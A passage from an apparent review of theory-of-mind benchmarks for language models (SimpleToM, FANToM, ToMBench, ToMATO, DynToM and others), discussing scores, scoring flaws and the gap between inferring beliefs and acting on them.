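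*q*² + (1 − *q*)² / 2

Setting this equal to the observed agreement of 0.87 gives a *q* of about 0.93. If a single annotator supplied each answer in the key, a perfect respondent would match about 93% of them. Disagreement among annotators could therefore explain a few percentage points of the models' shortfall on attitude, but not most of it.

Some attitudes are hard to determine even when the reader knows the whole story. In one published example, Andrew loves hats and Richard despises them. They find a hat in a glass bottle in the backyard, and Richard goes indoors. Andrew, who is negativistic, takes the bottle to his own room to show the hat off. Richard might be annoyed that Andrew is showing it off, glad that it has gone from the backyard, or indifferent to what Andrew keeps in his room. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by making the observer's preference contrast as sharply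 as possible with the mover's action, as with Sam and his duck. They acknowledge that real emotions are more complex and can build up over many events, which three labels for a single action can't capture.

Jev's confident answers were also wrong unusually often on OpenToM. Of the answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90%, 29% were wrong, compared with less than 10% on seven of the nine benchmarks that Chung and colleagues used. The model may have consistent misconceptions about these stories, or some of the benchmark's listed answers may be debatable. We can't tell which from the 29% figure, because it covers belief questions as well as attitude questions.

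The low exact-location scores are the least informative. The duck moves from a basket in the front yard to a backpack in the living room, and some objects move between houses. A model that names the room when the answer key lists the container gets no credit, even if it correctly tracks what Sam knows. The way researchers pose and score the question also seems to matter a lot. Sarangi and Salam, using the longer stories, measured 76% on first-order exact location for the untrained Qwen model, while Zhong and colleagues measured 48% for the same model.

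Xu and colleagues also asked the coarse and exact questions together to check whether the answers were consistent. GPT-4-Turbo's answers contradicted each other in 10% of first-order pairs when it answered the two questions separately, and in 3% when it answered them in the same session. Its exact-location score of 0.507 therefore probably comes more from difficulty naming the expected place than from inconsistency with what it had already inferred about the character.

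Xu and colleagues warn that machine-written prose may be biased and use a narrow range of words. Some of the situations are also odd, such as a cabbage in a treasure chest. The revision also left some hints in place. Words such as "thoughtful" and "gesture" were meant to trigger a rewrite, but a published story about two friends who love watermelon still calls Genesis's plan "thoughtful" and her moving a watermelon to the kitchen counter a "kind gesture". The annotators may have kept these words because they describe Genesis rather than her friend Felix. But the words can lead a model to judge the observer's feelings by the mover's character, which is the mistake the benchmark is meant to catch.

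The motives are also narrow. Every mover has one of three personalities and either likes or hates a single object, and the story usually states the reason for the move. None of the 23 questions is about why the mover acted or what either character will do next. A model has to distinguish Amy's motive from what Sam knows, but it never has to infer a motive from someone's actions.

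## Can models use a belief they have identified to predict and judge behaviour?

ToMi's questions about where a character will look only require a model to name a belief, and OpenToM has no questions about what a character will do next. Language models often predict or judge behaviour wrongly even after identifying the belief correctly. In one set of everyday stories, GPT-5 recognised 98.5% of the time that a character didn't know about a problem, but correctly predicted what the character would do only 64.4% of the time. Reminding a model of its own answer about the belief removes much of this gap. Having the model write out its reasoning removes most of the gap on some tests and much less on others.

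### The shopper and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, designed these stories to separate stating what someone believes from using it. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

- awareness: is Mary likely to know that the chips are mouldy? (no)
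- behaviour: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (pay)
- judgement: Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (yes)

A model can answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould and still predict that she will report it. It has then based that prediction on what is in the can, not on what Mary believes, much as a three-year-old points to where the marble really is.

Each story has two sentences. The first gives a fact that the main character is unlikely to know, and in the second the character acts without knowing that fact. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can. They cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws, locked phones and bad practices behind the scenes in restaurants. Four language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147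 that three crowdworkers all judged valid.

The 2026 version of the paper reports these scores. Each question has two options, so guessing would get 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 62.5% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
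| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1% | 32.9% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
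| o1-mini (reasoning) | 87.8% | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| o1, high effort (reasoning) | 98.7% | 60.2% | 33.3% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 85.4% | 66.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

All three questions are about the same stories, so differences in difficulty between stories can't explain the gap. GPT-5 answered the awareness question correctly for 98.5% of the stories and the behaviour question correctly for 64.4%. In at least 34.1% of the stories, it therefore answered correctly that the character didn't know the fact but predicted the wrong action, which is always what someone who knew the fact would do.

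Judgement was harder still for most models. Claude 3 Opus answered 98.3% of the awareness questions correctly but only 9.6% of the judgement questions, so it nearly always called a reasonable action unreasonable. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the judgement question on three of the models, and none scored above 30%. They use an imagined AI judge to show why such errors could matter. In their example, Alice packs her husband a lunch with contaminated carrots and he dies. The judge blames her because it overlooks that she didn't know the carrots were contaminated.

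Scores also varied with the situation. Models predicted behaviour well in stories about healthcare products, perhaps because safety training makes them careful with medical topics. Three of the strongest models judged behaviour somewhat better when the story involved an opaque container with unexpected contents, like the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Gu and colleagues suggest that these stories may be easier for models because they resemble a classic false-belief test.

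### Why the percentages need care

SimpleToM has no stories in which the character knows the fact, so the correct answer to the awareness question is always "no" and the correct judgement is always that the action was reasonable. A model that answered "no" to every awareness question would score 100% on awareness. This may explain why Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the table, scored 91.8% on awareness while Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%.

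Gu and colleagues left out true-belief questions because a model can answer them from the facts alone. But without them, the test can't detect models that assume characters are ignorant even when they aren't, as OpenAI's reasoning models often did on ParaphrasedToMi.

Scores also depend on how researchers extract a model's answer. Qwen2.5 7B averages 41.7% over the three questions in the table, but 69.4% in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, which takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B's judgement score, meanwhile, falls from 54.6% to 26.2%. The gap appears with both methods, and for Llama it is wider in the second study, with 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour.

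Gu and colleagues collected human answers on 50 of the stories. People's accuracy stayed high across all three questions and dropped much less than the models' did. *DialToM* (2026) reports a similar result from another benchmark, RecToM, where models could track mental states but failed to use them to predict behaviour.

### Reminders, instructions and worked examples

In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control instead of offering to help. When told to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour would be worried about safety because the toolbox contained a snake, and gave the same wrong answer. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

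Gu and colleagues tested several ways of helping three models. In one, the reminder, they repeated the awareness question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt. In another, the awareness instruction, they told the model to reason step by step and think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of.

| Help given | GPT-4o, behaviour | Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
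|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 58.2% | 67.0% | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| Step by step | 62.8% | 57.2% | 77.2% | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |
| Awareness instruction | 87.4% | 87.5% | 92.7% | 86.7% | 79.9% | 77.8% |
| Awareness instruction and reminder | 93.5% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 96.5% |

The last row shows that few of the stories are unclear or have wrong answers. It also suggests that these models can work out what follows from a belief but often don't use the belief unless the prompt draws attention to it. Gu and colleagues see the need for such specific hints as a sign of fragility, since in ordinary use nobody would remind an assistant of every relevant belief.

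The improvement may overstate what the models can do, because in SimpleToM a hint about awareness always points towards the right answer. On ToMi, similar hints from Wilf and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on true beliefs. To test whether this also happens in SimpleToM, researchers would need a version of Mary's story in which she opens the can first.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* looked at how much help three smaller open models needed. The reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, and adding a few steps of training on a solved question from the same family of stories raised it to 69.7%. Putting a solved question in the prompt, with no reminder or training, raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model had simply learned to take account of what people know, both scores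 should have risen. A solved example may supply knowledge as well as bring it out, so the study does not establish whether these models lack part of the ability or have it and fail to use it.

### From belief to action and back

SimpleToM's questions all go from what a person knows to what she does. BigToM, which Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023, also has questions that go the other way. According to Chung and colleagues, it uses causal templates for questions about beliefs and actions. Each template has slots for a character's desire, perception, resulting belief and action, which a language model fills in.

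In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a jug with it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The template produces three kinds of question:

- **Forward to belief.** Given whether Noor saw the swap, which milk does she think is in the jug?
- **Forward to action.** Given whether she saw it, will she use the jug or fetch more oat milk?
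- **Backward to belief.** Given that she uses the jug, and with no information about what she saw, which milk does she think it contains?

BigToM keeps the swap the same and varies whether Noor sees it, so it includes the true-belief cases that SimpleToM lacks. GPT-4's answers followed the same pattern as people's but were less reliable, and the other 2023 models struggled. Gu and colleagues object that the stories state outright what a character "sees" or "does not notice", so a model may succeed by matching those words. The templates also produce some odd scenes, such as a man who doesn't notice a power cut while using a projector.

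MMToM-QA (Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds questions about goals. The model gets a video and a text description of someone searching a flat. If a woman opens a fridge that contains an apple, closes it without taking anything and walks to a cupboard, she is probably not looking for an apple. If she walks past the fridge without opening it, her likely goal also depends on what she thinks is inside. People made the same joint inference of beliefs and desires about the student and the food trucks. The models tested, including GPT-4, could not do this reliably. A method that combined a language model with an explicit probability calculation did better.

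If a model has a single understanding of how beliefs and desires cause actions, the actions it predicts from beliefs and desires should be consistent with the beliefs and desires it infers from actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested this without requiring the model to reason as people do. They checked whether the model combined beliefs, desires and costs systematically, applied the same principles in different settings, and gave predictions that agreed with its explanations.

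In their first setting, a character called Jason is in a room with a closed box next to him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. In November 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, asked which container Jason would open, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

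They compared these answers with a rule-based model of human reasoning and with versions of it that ignored beliefs, desires or the effort of walking. GPT-4o's answers matched the full version best. The test is easy, though, because Jason should cross the room only when he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he likes. This happens in only 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o agreed more with the full model than with a rule that always chose the box, so it wasn't just following that rule.

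The second setting is a foreign film festival, where someone can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or another that starts in 90, and each may be action, romance or both. Every situation in the room has an exact counterpart at the festival. The researchers correlated GPT-4o's answers across the two settings, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
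|---|---|
| Action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from an action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from an action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from an action | 0.39 |

GPT-4o inferred beliefs in a similar way in both settings, but not desires. Some of the difference in its action predictions may be reasonable, because waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is not obviously as inconvenient as walking 50 steps. Muchovej and colleagues don't report how well people's answers would carry over from one setting to the other, so it is hard to know how far below 1 a good reasoner would score.

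The consistency test avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o only with itself. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason will walk to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes. When told that he walked to the basket, it should infer that he thought so. The researchers used Bayes' rule to work out which inferences GPT-4o's predictions implied, and its actual inferences did not match them closely in either setting. In a more lenient check, they gave GPT-4o a belief or desire it had inferred to explain an action and tested whether it would predict that action. It often did, but far from always.

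Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a theory of mind, and they expect other models to be similar. Their results support a narrower conclusion about one model from May 2024, which answered without written reasoning. The results also show that GPT-4o handles beliefs much more steadily than desires, a weakness that a false-belief score wouldn't reveal.

### Predicting others versus adapting to them

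In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call most theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for language models. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is choosing one's own actions well in response. They argue that we can't assume a language model will use its predictions of someone's behaviour, as we assume people will, so a question-and-answer test is the wrong way to find out how a model will deal with someone.

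Their simplest example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the points a player gives up compared with the best possible play:

regret per round = (1/*T*) · Σₜ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r*ₜ is what the player earned in round *t* and *r*\*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. Random play earns 0 on average when perfect play earns 1, so random play has a regret of 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's next move and calculated the regret it would have had from acting on those predictions.

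| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B (reasoning) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's move almost every time but played little better than at random. Even when the researchers told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, its regret was 0.24, about three times that of a program that started with no knowledge of the game.

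The reasoning model reversed the pattern, playing almost perfectly but predicting badly. Riemer and colleagues take this as further evidence that neither ability implies the other. The result is also the first sign that newer models narrow the gap, but only partly. When the partner's moves depended on the model's own, the reasoning model had a regret of 0.91 at Rock, Paper, Scissors, compared with 0.22 for the simple program. It did very badly against such a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but beat the program in a coordination game.

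Riemer and colleagues answer several objections. One is that choosing each move a third of the time is the game-theoretic solution, since no opponent can exploit it. They reply that this strategy protects against the worst possible opponent, but the actual opponent plays Rock every time. Another is that a little training on these games would fix the problem. They agree, but point out that companies don't usually retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt during the conversation. They also accept that prediction is enough when a person makes the final decision, for example when an AI system only provides information.

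A more basic objection is that the partner in these games has no beliefs worth tracking. The simple program does well by recording past moves and rewards, without representing a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by what it achieves. Their experiment is good evidence that a model's predictions may fail to guide its actions, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the knowing-doing gap. It is much weaker evidence about whether models can act on someone's false belief.

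### Acting on a teammate's belief

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) combines the two kinds of test. The model plays a text game with a teammate against two opponents. Objects move between containers while players come and go, and then a named player has to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team 1 point. Before the named player answers, the model can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to tell another player, or ask them, what a container holds.

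If the teammate has to answer and has missed a change, the model should tell them. If the teammate's belief is correct, the model should pass. If an opponent has to answer, the model should pass or lie. The model never has to describe anyone's belief, but it has to take that belief into account to choose well. Always choosing the same action would score 50% on each task.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, with and without written reasoning where possible, on 26 situations with ten variations each. Ten people did well on every task, but they came from online groups interested in AI alignment and were probably more attentive than average. The table shows results for six models without written reasoning. The first column gives scores on an ordinary question about what the misinformed teammate believes, and the others give scores in the game.

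| Model | States the teammate's false belief | Teammate is in the room or misinformed | Teammate has left; belief true or false | Model may itself be out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 76.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 91.7% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90.0% | 63.3% | 62.5% |
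| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 60.0% |

These models could all pass a Sally-Anne test, but in the third task only GPT-5.2-chat used the belief reliably. The others mostly told the teammate things the teammate already knew. In one example, an opponent put an orange in a bag while Claude Opus 4.6's teammate was watching. The teammate left and nobody touched the bag, but the model still gave up half a point to tell the teammate about the orange. With written reasoning, it inferred that the teammate already knew and did not send the message.

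A simple rule, telling the teammate if they have left the room, would explain much of this pattern. The rule scores 100% in the second column, where only misinformed teammates have left, and 50% in the third, where every teammate has left. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.3% and 60.0% in those columns. High scores in the second column, including GPT-4o's 90%, are therefore weak evidence that a model was tracking beliefs.

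The models might also have misunderstood the game or had a habit of being helpful. To check, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The average score on the third task for these six models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. They could choose the right action once they were given the beliefs, much like the models that received reminders in SimpleToM. The list consistently helped only one of the seven weakest models, so for weaker models, choosing an action based on known beliefs is a separate difficulty.

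Written reasoning helped more here than in SimpleToM. The best models came close to perfect scores on every task when they could reason first. They often began by listing who knew what, which gave them the same information as Ackerman's list. They were also better at deceiving opponents, giving up half a point to lie when an opponent had a correct belief and keeping it when the opponent was already wrong. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, and Ackerman suggests that character training may be the reason.

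Without written reasoning, newer models also improved on the tasks about other players, but not on the task about their own knowledge. In that task, the model leaves the room while others stay behind, so its information may be out of date and it is expected to ask its teammate. Four of the six models scored exactly 50%, the score a model would get by always choosing to pass.

The scoring of this task is questionable. If the chance that the contents are unchanged is *p*, passing earns *p* points on average. Asking earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points if the teammate answers truthfully, so passing is the better choice whenever the model thinks the contents are probably unchanged. Ackerman's other check is more convincing because it involves no points. When asked directly whether they knew for certain what the container held, the six models were right 61.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.0%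 when asked whether their teammate knew.

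## What do tests with conversation, emotions and changing minds add?

Most false-belief tests deal with one or two beliefs in a short story. Newer benchmarks add conversations that people leave and rejoin, emotions and desires alongside beliefs, and mental states that change from scene to scene. In one, a model has to list everything each character believes. Models usually score below people on these tests, especially when the task is to give consistent answers about the same scene or follow a change over time. Some of the gap comes from the tests themselves, because language models wrote many of the conversations and answers, and people often disagree with those answers.

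### Leaving and rejoining a conversation

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the narrated story with small talk, in 256 conversations written by an older OpenAI model. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee while Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's new dog. The others learn that it is a golden retriever before Kailey comes back. The model being tested reads the whole conversation and has to work out what she missed. Kim and colleagues preferred conversation because narrators tend to reveal mental states, with sentences such as "Carlos did not see this".

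All the questions about the dog depend on who knows its breed:

- **Belief.** What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- **Answerability.** Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? The model lists the names, then answers yes or no for each person.
- **Information access.** The model is told the breed and has to say who knows it, again as a list and then person by person.

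The correct answer to the belief question is that Kailey doesn't know. The wrong option repeats words from the conversation, so a model that answers by matching words will choose it.

FANToM's strict score works like joint accuracy. A model gets credit for a piece of information only if it answers every question about it correctly, not counting the belief question it answers in its own words. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 12.3%, or 26.6% when it reasoned step by step, while people scored 87.5%. When the researchers repeated the step-by-step test that October, the same version of GPT-4 scored 14.8%. Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model trained on other FANToM conversations, scored 53.7%. It matched people on individual types of question, but its answers were less consistent with each other than people's were.

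The comparison with people is stricter for models. Kim and colleagues didn't ask people the yes-or-no questions, because the lists already covered them. A model has to get those right too, for a total of about a dozen answers for each piece of information. If its errors were independent, a model that got 97% of single answers right would have a strict score of only 0.97¹², or 69%. The human score is also imprecise, because people answered only 32 sets of questions. They got 28 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 95%.

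### What newer models still get wrong

In a 2026 rerun on 174 of the question sets, GPT-5.5 had a strict score of 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The models did much better when choosing between two beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something, whereas people did about equally well on both.

The models sometimes answered as if people knew information they had missed. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story.

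Other errors came from inferring too little. In one conversation, Tatianna tells a group how she has used her own difficulties to help others, and one listener praises her for turning a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 drew no conclusion about the listeners' beliefs because nobody had stated them outright. Models also left people off their lists for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2023, when step-by-step reasoning made most models less likely to list people who didn't know something but more likely to omit people who did. OpenAI's reasoning models made a similar mistake on ToMi, where they treated true beliefs as false.

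Some of the listed answers are also disputable. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the listed answer, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition, since she wasn't there. A model answered that he believes she does know, because he seems to take her for Elena, which is at least as good a reading. The language model that wrote the conversation may have mixed up the names. Kim and colleagues removed about 8.6% of the question sets after workers marked them as wrong, but this one remained.

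We can learn little about consistency from later models' scores. In October 2026, Chung and colleagues used 1,805 of FANToM's two-option questions and scored each one separately. GPT-3.5 got 77.6% right, GPT-5.6 Luna 72.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 61.8%. The last two used little or no written reasoning. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reasoning models had their clearest lead on FANToM's stricter scoring, probably because their answers were more consistent.

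A model in FANToM only observes the conversation. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play repeated games instead. At Rock, Paper, Scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of differing sophistication and outperformed the human participants.

### Hints, faux pas and other mental states

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests theory of mind with questions that cover hints, persuasion, tactless remarks (faux pas), white lies and unexpected emotions as well as false beliefs. The researchers wrote the 2,860 multiple-choice questions by hand in Chinese, had GPT-4 translate them into English and checked the translation. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother congratulates him. The first question is what Mike probably feels (pride). The second is why he might feel guilty instead (his brother works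 without a day off to pay for the lessons).

In this first test, people averaged 85.4% and the best version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3%. On false-belief stories, however, GPT-4 did better than people. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many similar stories in circulation and the fixed pattern they follow.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, ran ToMBench on newer models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Comparing their scores with the original ones shows roughly where models improved, although the two papers may have averaged the questions differently.

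| Mental state | GPT-4, late 2023 | o3 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 82.8% | 92.3% | +9.5 |
| Knowledge | 52.1% | 61.7% | +9.6 |
| Emotion | 75.7% | 78.6% | +2.9 |
| Intention | 84.7% | 85.6% | +0.9 |
| Desire | 69.7% | 68.9% | −0.8 |
| Non-literal communication | 84.0% | 80.3% | −3.7 |

o3 did better on belief than the students who took the original test, who scored 89.3%. It was still about 20 points behind them on knowledge and 9 behind on non-literal communication. A benchmark that covered only belief would have shown most of the improvement and missed the categories where there was almost none.

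The knowledge questions are about what a character knows. In one, a robot called Tinklo lives on a space station and knows nothing about plants. It sways from side to side and sometimes bends to the ground, and the question is what it might be imitating. Sunflowers in the wind and a person smelling a rose are wrong, because Tinklo can't imitate something it doesn't know about. People got 93.3% of questions like this right, while two versions of GPT-4 got 26.7% and 3.3%. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, so the weaker version was nearly always choosing something the movements resembled, without considering what the character knew.

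When Chen and colleagues also scored the test by joint accuracy, every model's score fell by at least 20 points, compared with 13.6 for people. The gap between people and the best model grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points.

### Thoughts that the other speaker can't see

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to generate its characters' thoughts instead of having a test writer decide them. Two copies of Llama 3 talk to each other, each playing a person with a goal and a personality. Before each line of dialogue, the copy about to speak writes down a private thought that begins with set words such as "I feel" or "I think that he feels". The other copy sees only the spoken line. The private thought becomes the correct answer to a question about that moment.

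In one conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan to admit that something is wrong, and Ethan reveals that his restaurant is losing money. The question is how Liam feels when he says he can tell that something is bothering Ethan. The options include frustration that Ethan isn't being open, anxiety about raising the subject, and relief that Ethan has accepted help. The wrong options come from Liam's thoughts at other points in the conversation, so a model has to track when Liam has each feeling as well as recognise what he feels in general.

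Hiding the thoughts also produces misunderstandings. For example, Bob may falsely believe that Alice feels relieved when she is frustrated. ToMATO has 806 questions of this kind. The table shows how people, Llama 3.1 70B (the best model overall) and GPT-4o mini did on them.

| What the speaker is wrong about | People | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other person's beliefs | 84.4% | 62.8% | 60.2% |
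| Their intentions | 78.1% | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Their desires | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.8% |
| Their emotions | 71.9% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Their knowledge | 93.8% | 63.6% | 58.6% |

The models come close to people on desires and emotions, partly because people do worse on these than on beliefs or knowledge. Each human score comes from only 32 questions, so one answer changes it by about 3 percentage points. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that Llama also has an unfair advantage, because a closely related model generated the conversations.

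The characters' personalities made a small difference. Llama 3.1 70B was right about the thoughts of agreeable characters 85.0% of the time, compared with 80.4% for disagreeable ones. The study has no matching figures for people, so we can't tell whether people also find disagreeable characters harder.

### Does written reasoning help with social questions?

Gong and colleagues compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on ToMBench and ToMATO. The two Qwen models in the table give the fairest comparison because each can run with or without reasoning.

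| Models (without and with reasoning) | ToMBench, without | ToMBench, with | ToMATO, without | ToMATO, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 79.7% | 81.8% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 76.3% | 80.1% | 78.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.4% | 72.9% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 77.5% | 73.2% | 71.4% |

Reasoning raised scores for every pair on ToMBench but lowered them for every pair on ToMATO. Belief was among the areas where DeepSeek and Qwen3 8B gained most on ToMBench, with Qwen3 8B rising from 65.6% to 83.3%. On ToMATO, Qwen3 8B's score for working out what one speaker thought the other intended fell from 66.0% to 51.8%.

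Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms performance on difficult theory-of-mind questions. Their main evidence comes from Hi-ToM, where DeepSeek R1's wrong answers cluster at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But they limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly that many characters of English, so the limit may have cut off many of these answers before R1 reached a conclusion. When the researchers made Qwen3 8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and give an answer, its Hi-ToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. The model could have improved because it answered before reaching the limit, or because long reasoning was hurting it, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

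On ToMATO the effect is smaller and harder to attribute to the limit. Making Qwen3 32B stop after 1,000 tokens raised its score from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its score without reasoning. Giving o3 more reasoning effort made almost no difference.

The study also examined whether models use the answer options as a shortcut. DeepSeek R1 scored 54.9% on Hi-ToM with options and 69.1% without them. With options, its written reasoning was often a search for ways to justify one of them. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored much higher on HopToM with options than without, so including them can raise or lower a score.

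The researchers then had models reason before seeing the options. This helped on Hi-ToM, where the answer is a place named in the story, but not on ToMBench or ToMATO. In one ToMBench story, Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang while they watch other children play. A model reasoned that the smile might mean they should go to the park, which was not among the options. The listed answer is that Xiao Hong is suggesting they make new friends together. Questions about motives can have many reasonable answers, and a model is marked correct only if it picks the listed one.

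### Following a change over several scenes

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, a benchmark that tests whether models can follow mental states as they change. Each of its 1,100 storylines has five linked scenes between two people. GPT-4-Turbo first generated a plan of what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in every scene, and why each change happens. It then generated dialogue to match the plan, which also provides the answers to the benchmark's 78,100 questions.

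In one storyline, Angela is worried because Kevin is unhappy in his job. When they meet again, things have got worse, and she suggests a training programme. Some questions are about a single scene, such as what Angela feels when they first meet. Others are about whether her feelings changed, what caused the change, or how they developed across all five scenes.

The ten models in the study averaged 33.0%, which is 44.7 points below the human average of 77.7%. The models' average is a poor guide to the best models, though. GPT-4o scored 64.0%, 13.7 points below people, while DeepSeek-V2 scored 7.2%. A score that low on multiple-choice questions suggests trouble with the answer format as well as trouble understanding the characters, so GPT-4o's results are better evidence of what makes the questions difficult.

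| Mental state | One scene, people | One scene, GPT-4o | Across scenes, people | Across scenes, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83.8% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 44.5% |
| Emotion | 89.5% | 91.7% | 78.7% | 45.8% |
| Intention | 79.0% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 51.9% |
| Action | 76.7% | 95.1% | 76.3% | 55.6% |

GPT-4o did better than people on three of the four kinds of single-scene question, but much worse when it had to connect scenes. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it could often answer the single-scene questions by matching the wording of the dialogue.

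They also grouped each question about a change with the questions about the states before and after it. For beliefs, GPT-4o answered every question correctly in 13% of these groups. In another 16%, it was right about the change but wrong about at least one of the states. So more than half of its correct answers about changes in belief came with a mistake about the belief before or after the change.

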